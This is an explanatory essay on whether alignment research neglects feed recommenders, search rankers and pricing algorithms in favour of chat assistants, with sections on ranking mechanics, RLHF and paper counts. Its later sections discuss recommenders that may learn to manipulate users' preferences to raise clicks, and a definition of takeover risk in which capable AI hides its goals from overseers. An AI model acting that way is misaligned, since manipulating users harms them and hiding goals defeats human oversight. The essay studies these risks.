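# Alignment research on chat assistants and on the recommenders, rankers and pricing systems that never converse

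## How a system can shape behavior without speaking

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want and keep them from doing harm. Most of the published work now concerns chat assistants, which are language models trained to answer and act on requests in conversation. Feeds, search engines and pricing software are also tuned to raise a measured outcome, but they do it by choosing what people see or pay, without conversing with them. These systems, called *silent optimizers* here, affect billions of people and perhaps influence what they want.

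Some researchers regard silent optimizers as a central case that alignment research neglects. Others would keep the effort on language models and the agents that developers build from them, and some think chat assistants and silent optimizers pose the same problem. Whether alignment research studies silent optimizers too little depends partly on how these systems work and partly on what "alignment" means.

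A recommender can change how long people stay on a site by reordering posts, without asking them to stay. Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, describe a new model for ordering posts in the feed of LinkedIn, a professional network with 1.2 billion members. In tests against the old model, time spent rose by 2.10%, and likes, comments and reshares rose by 3.52%.

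### From a pool of posts to a feed

A *recommender* is software that picks a few items for a person out of a very large number. When someone opens a feed, the software first cuts the whole stock of posts down to a pool small enough to examine closely, a step that engineers call candidate retrieval. On X, formerly Twitter, part of the pool comes from accounts that the user follows. For the rest, according to the notes that X (2026) published with its code in May, one model turns the user's past activity into a list of numbers, another turns each post into a list of the same length, and the system fetches the posts whose lists match the user's best. (The match is a dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.)

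*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports a pool of about 1,700 candidate posts in the 2025 version of the code. The music service in *Gryphon* (2026) retrieved 10,000 candidates per request and passed 3,000 of them on. Retrieval has to be fast, but it can be crude as long as it doesn't lose good items.

A slower, more accurate model then estimates how likely this person is to take each of several actions on each candidate. X's model predicts fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post, muting its author and reporting it. The estimates come from records of past behavior. Roughly, the model works out how similar people treated similar posts, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 primer from the Knight First Amendment Institute. Recorded behavior of this kind,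 such as clicks, replies, watch time and return visits, is called *engagement*.

The system now holds fifteen probabilities for each post and needs a single number to sort by. That number is the *ranking score*, and the usual recipe for it is a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the platform gives that action. On X, blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, so a post likely to provoke them ranks lower. Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the probabilities and the weights are different kinds of quantity. The probabilities are forecasts, which can be right or wrong, while the weights are the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth.

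The choice of weights can change which post ranks first. In X's published weights for 2023, a reply was worth 13.5 points and a like 0.5. In August 2026 a like was still worth 0.5, but a reply was worth 5. Suppose one post has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, a second has chances of 4% and 2%, and no other actions count. Under the 2023 weights the posts score 0.235 and 0.29, so the second, which is more likely to get a reply, ranks first. Under the August 2026 weights they score 0.15 and 0.12, so the first post ranks first, even though the predicted chances are the same. The effect across a whole feed may be small. When Li and Gao applied the new weights in a simulation built from posts about the 2024 US election, the order barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.995 between the old and new rankings.

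Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* that the August figures also gave about 20 points for copying a post's link, 40 times the value of a like. The weights change often. Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that Twitter stored them apart from its code for this reason. The company had already changed the file once by the time he wrote, soon after the release.

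If a platform sorted by score alone, one or two favorite authors could fill the feed. So platforms reorder the selected items by a different criterion, a step called *re-ranking*. X lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly. After the sort, it also removes spam and violent posts and mixes in advertisements.

The user's next actions become training data. LinkedIn's engineers treat each showing of a post as one example, labeled with the actions the member took, and they keep only a tenth of the showings that drew no click. They trained the older model on three weeks of these records and then updated it daily with the newest ones. They update the new model daily in the same way. The records contain no reactions to posts that the system left out. People also pay more attention to the top of a list, so a click partly reflects the post's position.

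None of this requires the system to know any one person well. Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute primer reports that on most platforms people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. The system's influence is visible only in aggregate. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network and lowered the chance that users would see it in their feeds. Lowering that chance by 10% left the post's reach almost unchanged, while lowering it by 20% shrank its reach tenfold. He attaches no importance to the exact numbers, which come from a simplified model, but they illustrate how a modest change in ranking, invisible to the author and readers, can determine whether most of a network sees a post.

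### Search results and prices

A search engine goes through much the same sequence, but starts with a query. It fetches documents that match the query, scores them, shows them in order, logs the clicks and uses the logs to adjust the scoring. *Retrieval-as-a-Service* (2026) notes that engineers often model recommendation and advertising as retrieval problems too. A platform has almost complete control over what it recommends, but less over search results, because someone who searches for a bus timetable will notice if the results are about something else.

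Many rankers learn from pairs of items which of the two should rank higher. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on industrial recommenders, lists RankNet, an early method, among them. RankNet gives each item a score and converts the difference between two scores into the probability that one item belongs above the other. Developers use much the same calculation when training chat assistants.

A pricing algorithm sets a price, observes sales and adjusts the price. Suppose a shop pays $6 for a lamp and sells 100 a week at $10, for a profit of $400. The software tries $11, sales drop to 85, and profit rises to $425. At $12 the shop sells 65 and makes $390, so the software goes back to $11. It keeps testing nearby prices because demand changes with the season and with what rivals charge. Customers see only the price, and they can respond only by buying or not buying. The software's objective is profit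 itself, which is what the firm wants, but when rivals run similar software, their prices can settle above the competitive level without any agreement between the firms.

### How developers train a chat assistant

A chat assistant starts as a language model that developers *pretrain* on an enormous body of text to predict the next fragment from what came before. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further in the three stages that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. They first fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. Then they collect human comparisons of answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score, to move the model toward answers that the reward model rates highly.

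A *reward model* is trained to predict human judgments, and its predictions then serve as the objective. Developers need one because reinforcement learning takes far more scores than people could supply. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that developers ask people to compare two answers instead of grading one because grades are inconsistent. One person may give an answer seven out of ten and another may give it five, but they may still agree on which of two answers is better.

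The reward model assigns a score r to each answer, and the scores have to reproduce the comparisons. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard formula:

P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either one. If answer A scores one point higher, it predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time, and with a two-point lead, about 88%. During reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the assistant drifts from its earlier version. Without this penalty, the assistant tends to learn to give odd answers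 that the reward model overrates.

In practice, developers repeat this cycle many times with fresh comparisons, and often have another AI model judge them. Some skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it alongside the standard method. Developers also train on tasks with checkable results, such as code that must pass a test.

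Both the feed and the assistant depend on a learned predictor of human reactions, but the reactions differ. People who compare two answers are asked for their opinion about quality, whereas the platform has to decide what it means when someone scrolls past a post. The optimization also happens at different times. In the standard feed, training only improves the predictions, and the system favors high-scoring posts when it ranks them. Reinforcement learning trains the assistant itself to produce high-scoring answers.

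| System | Output | Feedback signal | Who gives instructions | Text to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | Written answers and actions | Comparisons by people or AI judges, checkable results | The user, in words, within the developer's rules | Answers, often with written reasoning |
| Feed recommender | An ordered list of other people's posts | Clicks, replies, watch time, mutes | The platform, through the weights | None from the system itself, only scores and partial code |
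| Search ranking | An ordered list of documents | Clicks on results | The user through a query, the platform through the scoring | The query, but no explanation of the order |
| Pricing algorithm | A price | Sales and profit | The seller | None |

Users have some influence over a feed. They can mark a post as "not interested", and on X that signal has counted heavily against similar posts. But this only trains the system through hints, which convey much less than a request would.

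The last column of the table needs some qualification because X has published a good deal of code. Bekavac and Mayer traced the finished timeline back through the 2025 release, about 615,000 lines, and found 13 points where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that the release does not contain. The components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. X's May 2026 release adds a small pretrained model that outsiders can run. Even a complete release would give an auditor only numbers and program code, without any reasons stated by the system itself.

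Silent systems can contain language models. They count as silent because the user neither makes a request nor gets an answer. X's engineers adapted the design of their current ranker from Grok-1, a language model. LinkedIn's engineers use a small language model to condense members' profiles into numbers for the ranker. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has told investors, in remarks quoted by Bekavac and Mayer, that the company is merging language models with the recommenders behind Facebook and Instagram.

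### Proxies, loops and time horizons

Platforms care about revenue and about whether people come back next year, but neither can guide a system that must choose a post this second. In the primer, Narayanan defines engagement as a score that depends only on a user's moment-to-moment actions. He sees this as its great advantage, because every post shown brings an immediate result. However, engagement is a proxy for what platforms care about.

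*Objective misspecification* is a gap between the quantity a system is built to raise and the outcome people want from it. YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click until 2012, when it switched to expected watch time because misleading thumbnails had spread across the site. Watch time is also a proxy, so the change narrowed one gap but left room for others. Researchers can look for a gap by comparing engagement with *stated preference*, which is what people say they want when asked. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on Twitter and found that users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking algorithm chose for them.

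A *feedback loop* is a cycle in which a system's outputs change the behavior it later learns from. For example, a feed shows someone several football clips, logs a few clicks on them, and shows more football the next day. The cycle can also affect what people post. Narayanan cites evidence that US politicians became less civil online because uncivil posts drew more attention, and this change gave the ranking systems more such posts to learn from.

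*Preference shift* is a change in what a person wants, caused by what a system showed them. For example, someone with no interest in chess watches the chess videos that a feed happened to place first, and a month later looks for tournaments. The click records can look the same as if the system had gotten better at finding what the person already liked, because both can produce a rising number of clicks on chess. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs some evidence of what the person would have wanted without the feed.

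*Myopic* optimization targets only the next response, and *long-horizon* optimization targets the total over many later responses. A myopic feed picks the video that a viewer is most likely to watch now, while a long-horizon feed might pass over that video for one that brings the viewer back every evening for a month. The gains from changing a person's tastes come only later, so a myopic objective doesn't reward such a change, although the system may still cause it by accident.

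The weighted sum appears myopic because every term predicts a reaction to the current post. But the company chooses between rankers based on results over a longer period. Engineers test a new ranker on a share of users and tend to keep it if the main measures improve. LinkedIn's measures include total time spent, and the test in *Gryphon* ran for seven days with total listening time as the main measure. This selection favors rankers that raise the total over the whole test, by any means, even if each ranking decision is based only on predictions about the next click.

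### Three meanings of "alignment"

Whether a feed with these properties is misaligned depends on the standard. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, begin by asking what has to be aligned, and with what. They identify and name three answers in the research literature.

*Task Reliability* means that a system's measurable behavior matches what its developers intend. Research on it includes training chat assistants to follow instructions or to invent fewer facts.

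A system fails the test of *Social Judiciousness* if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create undesirable social trends or make existing ones worse. Alignment therefore applies to the software and its setting together, because the same ranking model could be harmless in a recipe app and damaging in a news feed during an election.

*Takeover Avoidance* comes from concern that future AI systems more capable than people might pursue objectives of their own and hide them until humans could no longer interfere. Jha and colleagues call a system misaligned in this sense if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". The discussion around the definition narrows it to the targets of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, although the quoted words alone could also cover a recommender that raised its score by making people compulsive.

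Suppose engineers who want more clicks on a feed install a better ranker, and clicks go up. The feed succeeds by the standard of Task Reliability. But it fails on Social Judiciousness if the additional clicks come from posts that turn neighbors against each other, or from people who cannot stop scrolling. Jha and colleagues use this case, a recommender that maximizes clicks and fosters addiction or polarization, to show that the two standards can conflict. The conflict grows as the technology improves, because a ranker that predicts clicks more accurately finds more of the harmful posts that people click on. Whether real feeds polarize anyone is a separate question that requires experiments.

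The feed passes on Task Reliability only if the intention that counts is the narrow one of raising clicks. YouTube's managers presumably wanted viewers to enjoy the site, and clicks were a means to that. Judged by this broader intention, the click-ranked YouTube of 2011 failed on Task Reliability as well. The ambiguity is smaller with a chat assistant, because anyone can compare its answer with the request the user typed. A feed's user types no request, so Task Reliability has to be judged by what the platform's managers wanted.

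Whether alignment research neglects feeds also depends on the standard of alignment used. If the standard is Takeover Avoidance, the field may be right to spend little time on feeds, unless studying them helps researchers understand more capable systems. Social Judiciousness makes feeds an obvious subject for research, because the software ranks posts for more than a billion people.

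## How much alignment research is about chat assistants?

Language models appear to dominate recent alignment research, but the available counts do not give their exact share. Researchers have sorted papers by topic rather than by the type of system studied, and their samples or definitions often exclude recommenders. Most of the counts are for AI safety as a whole, which includes alignment.

### The largest count

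Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, examined 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences, which cover machine learning or language processing, supplied 97.5% of the papers. The other three cover ethics and society. The ten do not include the main conference on recommenders or any conference on search.

A language model used titles and abstracts to sort every paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability, or everything else. A second pass removed safety and ethics papers that mentioned the concern only in passing, which left 2,182 papers on safety and 4,226 on ethics. To check the labels, Silva and Oduro ran a different language model on samples. The two models agreed on which papers to keep 98% of the time in the first pass and 85% of the time in the second, but much of the agreement in the second pass could be due to chance.

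Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of all accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total, and safety overtook them in 2025. The two groups use very different evidence:

| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on automated metrics | 94% | 69% |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Use data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
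| Draw on deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The second row may overstate how detached safety research is from people, because Silva and Oduro did not count a mention of catastrophic risk alone as a mention of harm to people. The last three rows matter more for silent optimizers. A feed affects people through what they do after seeing it, so studying it usually requires participants, a working platform or an audit. Safety researchers at these conferences rarely use any of the three.

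Silva and Oduro make clear that they chose the definition of safety themselves. It covers work that tries to understand very capable AI systems, or to stop them from pursuing the wrong goals, escaping human control or helping people do great harm. They took this narrow definition from the safety frameworks of leading AI companies, because those frameworks determine which risks oblige a company to act. Under it, a paper on a feed that spreads misinformation would probably count as ethics, and a paper on predicting clicks would count as general machine learning. So even a safety class with no recommender papers would not show that safety researchers overlook recommenders.

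A broader definition of safety changes the result a great deal. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted papers from many of the same conferences and counted robustness and explainability as safety. Silva and Oduro compared the two sets of labels and found that their own first pass had classed only 27% of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers as safety. It had put most of the rest under reliability or general machine learning.

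The only papers that Silva and Oduro counted by type of system are 254 that focus on race, of which about 79 study language models or other generative models. They made no such count for safety papers, but the subfields give a rough idea. Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), alignment training and safeguards all grew as companies released chat models, and together they make up 43% of the safety papers. Interpretability (research on how models work internally) accounts for another 35%, but some of it concerns image generators and small experimental models.

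The mix of subfields also changed. The share of safety papers about understanding models fell from 56% in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while the share about attacking, defending, testing and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, fell from 18% to 0.6%. This theory could apply to a pricing algorithm as well as to a chat assistant. Its share fell because the field grew, while the number of papers on it stayed about the same, at roughly six in 2020 and eight in 2025.

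### Samples that leave recommenders out

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) looked for research on what happens after a company releases a system. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six US universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025, and classified 1,178 as safety and reliability research. They also searched titles and abstracts for words that suggest risks in use, such as "misinformation", "clinician" and "addictive". About 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers matched. For behavioral risks, which include persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), they found 6 company papers and 16 university papers, none of which dealt with addiction. The peer-reviewed version, published in 2026, uses the same sample.

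The 4% comes from about 67 papers out of 1,527, after dividing credit among co-authors. The 1,527 are all of the companies' papers on generative AI, including those that have nothing to do with safety. The 4% therefore doesn't support the claim in the AI Disclosures Project's summary for general readers, *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), that 96% of the companies' "safety" output stops at concerns that arise before release. Keyword searches also miss papers that discuss a risk in other words.

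This sample also can't measure how much researchers neglect recommenders. Strauss and colleagues found papers in the main database by searching for terms such as "language model", "GPT", "transformer" and "generative model". Studies of how Facebook's feed affects its users would usually contain none of these terms, so the search would miss most of them, however many the same companies and universities had written.

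The results suggest that the gap may not be specific to feeds. If few researchers publish on how chat assistants affect their users' behavior, then feeds and assistants share the problem that companies hold the evidence. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies have the usage records and have financial reasons not to publish findings that could hurt their products. The same is true of platforms that run feeds.

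In *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review with a much wider definition of safety, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) found a field that was not mainly about chat. They searched for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", added others by following up influential work, and ended with 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. Chat assistants did not form a group of their own in the technical work, which fell into three main groups: agents that must learn without taking dangerous actions, classifiers that must cope with noisy data, and defenses against inputs designed to fool a model.

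However, the search ended in November 2023, before most of the growth in Silva and Oduro's count. It also largely missed unreviewed papers and forum posts, where many alignment researchers publish first. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also excluded papers whose results applied only to one narrow use of AI, which would remove many papers about recommenders. Their review is good evidence that safety research used to be more varied, but it provides little evidence about feeds.

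Two publications give more direct evidence of what specialists regard as central. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) analyzes 94 influential alignment papers, starting from four that each have more than 1,000 citations. Three of the four concern language assistants, and the fourth, from 2017, set out the method of learning from human comparisons that developers later used to train those assistants. Because the starting papers were chosen by expert judgment, they show which work has prestige but not how researchers divide their time. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a guide to the field with about 800 links, defines AI safety as technical work on *future* systems, which excludes feeds already in use.

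### How the focus moved to language models

Ten years ago, the typical example in alignment research was a robot. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an agenda that shaped much of the later work, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) illustrated their problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. They were most concerned about systems with direct control over the world, such as software that runs an industrial process, because people might not be able to correct the harm. They thought systems that only "output a recommendation to human users, such as speech systems" had relatively limited potential to cause harm. By this reasoning, feeds and chat assistants were both low priorities.

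From about 2019, some researchers treated recommenders as an alignment problem, and one proposal that year called for making them a priority. Recommenders were a convenient example because they were already used on a huge scale and visibly optimized for a proxy. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) proposed that designers borrow methods from alignment research, such as learning values directly from the people affected. It also described platforms that had already changed their recommenders to promote diversity, well-being or factual accuracy.

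In *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, Carvalho (2022) trained recommenders with different objectives in a simulated toy society and compared their effects on it. Those that maximized engagement generally did more damage than aligned ones. Competition between recommenders usually left the society better off than engagement maximizers did. A toy society cannot establish what happens on a real platform, but the design illustrates that alignment researchers want to know how optimizing a recommender's objective affects the world.

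In the same years, alignment research on language models was only beginning. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues wrote in the DeepMind paper *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) that the behavior of such systems had received "comparatively little attention". Most earlier work had imagined an agent that acts on a person's behalf, often in the physical world. Kenton and colleagues argued for studying language models more because the models were improving fast, a system that can only produce text should be easier to control, and it might be able to explain itself in words that people understand. They excluded search engines, although they expected much of their discussion to apply to other systems that provide information.

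OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers rose from 160 to 580 between 2023 and 2024. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes language models as the usual subject of alignment experiments, because they are the most generally capable systems and developers are building agents around them.

Recommenders remained a familiar example even as the research moved elsewhere. In December 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called algorithmic feeds "the first at-scale misaligned AIs", as quoted by the AI Disclosures Project. Some research also continued, such as *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), which describes feeds as systems that work as designed but optimize signals that diverge from what people value. This line of work may have stayed the same size while research on language models outgrew it, as happened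 with agent foundations, but none of the counts can confirm that.

### Research under other names

Recommenders have a large research field outside alignment. *AI alignment* (Bojic, 2024) reports a February 2024 search of Scopus, an index of scientific publications, that found 31,790 publications on recommender systems. That is more than fourteen times the number of safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count, although Bojic's search covered many more venues and years.

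Most of this research tries to make recommendations more accurate. Only 1,805 of the publications, or about 6%, also matched one of six social topics. Privacy matched 853 and bias 655, while polarization matched 39, misinformation 23 and addiction 4. Bojic concludes that scientists have largely neglected how recommenders affect society.

The smallest of these numbers probably understate the amount of research. Bojic combined each topic with the keyword "recommender systems", an engineer's term. A psychologist who studies compulsive scrolling may write about "social media use", and a political scientist may write about "echo chambers" without mentioning recommenders. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) covers enough measurements to group them by the effects they measure on individuals, items and whole ecosystems. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) has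 authors from journalism, law, psychology, political science, AI alignment and other fields, which suggests how widely the relevant work is scattered.

Even so, researchers in these fields often ask different questions from alignment researchers. Fairness and discrimination account for 42% of the ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's count, privacy for 23%, and misinformation and public discourse for only 4%. None of the twenty ethics subfields in their scheme is specifically about systems that change what people want. A fairness researcher might ask whether a feed gives women's job advertisements the same exposure as men's, but a feed could pass that test and still keep everyone scrolling longer than they would like. Economists have studied how recommenders can increase purchases and the variety of products sold, which are the seller's goals. They treat pricing algorithms mainly as a question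 of competition.

Recommender research would be the natural place to study whether a feed has the right objective, but three researchers in the field, Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025), argue in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* that its usual methods are poorly suited to the question. A typical experiment tests how well a model can predict which items people chose in the past. The model scores well if it picks the items users found anyway, whether or not they were glad to have found them. Said and colleagues describe this assumption as treating behavior as truth.

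This assumption hides the two problems that would interest an alignment researcher most. If a click counts as proof that someone wanted an item, no experiment can reveal a gap between clicks and wants, so objective misspecification is ruled out by definition. Preference shift can't be detected either, because the fixed record contains only what people did under the old system, not how they would have changed in response to what the new one showed them.

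Said and colleagues cite a review of studies on recommender evaluation from 2017 to 2022, in which 32% of the papers used a single measure of quality and over 70% used three or fewer. They say researchers now discuss fairness and user autonomy but rarely build either into a system. They also say, from their own experience, that reviewers have objected to research on people because it did not improve an algorithm. They present their paper as a provocation, but *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes the same habit of treating behavior as the measure of satisfaction and cites a growing body of work that objects to it. The field has begun to build better tools, including POPROX, a platform that helps academics evaluate recommenders with real users, but Said and colleagues report that researchers have yet to adopt such tools consistently.

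### Neglected by whom?

Alignment researchers have probably neglected recommenders, rankers and pricing systems in recent years. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from which subfields grew, which papers specialists treat as central and how they define their field. Research as a whole has not neglected these systems, judging by the number of papers. It has more plausibly neglected particular questions, such as whether a feed's objective matches what its users want, or whether the feed changes their tastes over months.

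Many people have already studied feeds, so an alignment researcher new to the subject first needs to know what they found, whereas almost any competent work would help if nobody had studied them. But research communities do not mix easily. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in AI safety and AI ethics and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. About 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the links between the two. Their study did not include recommender conferences, but AI safety and AI ethics researchers already publish at the same events, so they seem more likely to meet than alignment and recommender researchers are.

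Published papers also omit much of what companies learn from testing rankers on their users, because the companies keep it private. The AI Disclosures Project gives the example of Facebook, which withheld its internal research on how its engagement-driven algorithms harmed users. Outsiders may therefore have little evidence on questions that a platform's own staff have already investigated.

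## The view that silent optimizers are a central and neglected case

Some researchers think the field neglected an important problem when it shifted toward language models. Alignment researchers worry that a powerful system will pursue a badly chosen objective and that people will notice too late to correct it. Recommendation feeds already fit much of this description, so on this view researchers can study real examples of such failures now.

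### A click-maximizer that changes its users

The best-known argument comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He considers an algorithm that maximizes the chance that a user clicks on what it shows. Russell argues that changing the user's preferences can work better than showing more of what the user already likes, because the algorithm can make the user more predictable and then pick items the user is likely to click on. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable.

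Suppose a man with mixed interests clicks on 10 posts a day. If his feed showed him angry posts about one political party instead, he would click on only 8 a day for the first 30 days, but 20 a day after that. After 30 days, the angry feed would have 240 clicks, compared with 300 for the original feed. The totals would be equal on day 36, and after a year the angry feed would have 6,940 clicks to the original's 3,650. A myopic algorithm would therefore not favor the angry feed, but a long-horizon one would, provided it could discover the pattern.

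Russell's argument contains three claims, which need different kinds of evidence. One is that the incentive exists, which is a claim about the objective. It holds if the objective counts later clicks and if showing people things can change their tastes so that they click more.

Whether deployed systems act on the incentive is an empirical question. To act on it, a system has to find the strategy in very noisy data, and the gain may be tiny compared with that from showing people what they already like.

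The claim that large political effects follow is about whole societies. Russell's list of consequences includes the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO. Even if feeds do manipulate people, these effects might not follow, because the changes could be small or have nothing to do with politics. The effects could also occur without any manipulation, if feeds spread anger simply by giving angry people what they like.

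Russell later softened his political claim but not his claim about deployed systems. In his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he still writes that these algorithms "will" learn to manipulate people into clicking more predictably, but he says this "may be contributing" to polarization and extremism. For the manipulation claim, he cites a magazine article he co-wrote, which called for testing algorithms in trials like those used for drugs. He has since studied such manipulation with Berkeley colleagues. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, reports that the team proposed a way for companies to choose algorithms that keep a user's tastes closer to how they would change naturally.

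Feeds matter to Russell because he thinks AI researchers make a basic mistake. They define an objective and build a machine to achieve it, even though people can rarely state their objectives completely and correctly. He wants machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from human behavior.

Feeds also show a problem with this remedy. If behavior is the main evidence of what people want, a machine that can change behavior can also change the evidence. Russell lists this as an open problem and says researchers must make sure that AI systems have no incentive to change human preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

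### Harm without a plan

A newer version of the view does not require an algorithm that looks ahead. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Kristina Lerman observes that quick reactions such as anger and envy are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgments, so a model trained on clicks learns mostly about them. A feedback loop reinforces this, and the effects build up across millions of users. If Lerman is right, more data and better predictions could make the problem worse.

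Lerman gives the example of MusicLab, an experiment in which people rated songs by unknown artists. When the site ranked songs by earlier downloads, a few songs dominated, and how well a song did varied widely between identical copies of the site. A song's quality, measured in a group that didn't see the ranking, was a poor predictor of its success. MusicLab did not personalize anything, so a ranking can shape what a crowd chooses without a model of any individual. Lerman's larger claims about polarization and mental health synthesize other people's findings, and she acknowledges that the causal effect of social media on mental health is still disputed.

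*Constructive Alignment* (2026) criticizes alignment research on similar grounds. Much of the literature tries to match a system's behavior to people's existing preferences, although AI systems help to form those preferences. The paper proposes that researchers measure and govern this influence. By this account, the field has neglected how feeds shape preferences, and the same question will come up with any assistant that people use every day for years.

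### Could feeds lock in values?

Some supporters worry about *lock-in*, in which some feature of the world, usually a bad one, stays fixed for a long time. In *Recommender Alignment for Lock-In*, Lamerton imagines a user, Alice, who slightly prefers blue to green. A feedback loop fills her feed with blue posts, including the most extreme and persuasive ones, until she sees almost nothing about green and forgets its details. If "blue" is an ideology that discourages criticism, the feed keeps out the arguments that might have weakened it.

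Lamerton admits that the evidence on polarization is inconclusive, but thinks recommenders are a good place to intervene whether or not they caused the problem. But if feeds have little effect on what people believe, changing them will have little effect either. Lamerton also warns against remedies that suppress disagreement or put one authority in charge of content, since these could cause lock-in themselves.

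*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical model of how lock-in could happen. Many users and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user makes noisy measurements and tells the system what they believe. The system combines these beliefs and reports the result, which the users treat as independent evidence. But the result is partly based on what they told the system earlier, so they count their own evidence twice and grow too confident.

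Let N be the number of participants, including the system. Let λ₁ be the weight that the system gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the system's. Beliefs converge on the truth if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ ≤ 1

and never do if the product is greater than 1. With 100 users, it is enough for both weights to exceed 0.1. In simulations with a product of 0.9, the group found the truth. With a product of 1.1, it settled on a false value every time.

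Qiu and colleagues built the model for language models and tested the hypothesis on records of conversations with GPT models. They call the echo chambers created by recommenders the closest analogy, and note that reviews of the evidence on these echo chambers have reached no definite conclusion. A feed also differs from their system in adapting to each person. If every user had a separate loop, N would be 2, and λ₁λ₂ alone would have to exceed 1 for lock-in to occur. At least one side would then have to trust the other's belief more than its own. Real recommenders fall between separate loops and a single shared one, because they also learn from similar users. A feed also asserts nothing, so the model applies only if people take what they see there as evidence of what is true. Feeds could conceivably cause lock-in, but nobody has shown that this is happening.

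### Vendrov and Nixon's case for working on recommenders

*Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (Vendrov and Nixon, 2019) proposes that effective altruists, who look for the problems on which extra work does the most good, make recommenders a priority. Vendrov and Nixon define an aligned recommender as one that serves what its users would want if they had more information and more time to think, and that needs little effort to steer. One of their examples accepts goals in plain words, such as "become more physically fit", and adjusts its suggestions slightly to help. They treat search engines and shopping sites as less central cases because people say there what they are looking for, and they do not discuss pricing software.

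Their main argument is that work on recommenders would help with *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as people, because the two share technical problems. Intelligence agencies and marketers constantly try to game large platforms, which tests robustness more severely than a company's own staff could. Developers of both kinds of system also have to make good use of limited human feedback, explain the system's choices and allow for human biases. Because recommenders have billions of users and the largest records of real human decisions, researchers could quickly find out which ideas work. Many researchers at the time were testing their ideas in toy worlds and on simulated robots.

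Parts of this argument are out of date. Vendrov and Nixon listed natural language understanding among the shared problems, but the major advances on it came from language models. Chat assistants now also have huge audiences and plenty of feedback, so recommenders stand out less as a testing ground than they did in 2019.

Vendrov and Nixon also estimated the direct benefit of aligning recommenders. They estimated that people spent 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million years of human time every year. They assumed that aligned recommenders would make this time 1% better, which would mean the world loses 1 million quality-adjusted life years (years of life in full health) annually without them.

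The 1% is a guess, and they could easily imagine the loss being 100 times larger or smaller. A loss 100 times larger would equal all the time people spend on these services, so it makes sense only if the damage extends to the rest of people's lives. They guessed that aligning recommenders would solve 1% to 10% of the AGI alignment problem, but could imagine 0.1% or 90%. Vendrov added that he had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything". They also saw a roughly 30% chance that their whole model was wrong in a way that dramatically undermined the analysis.

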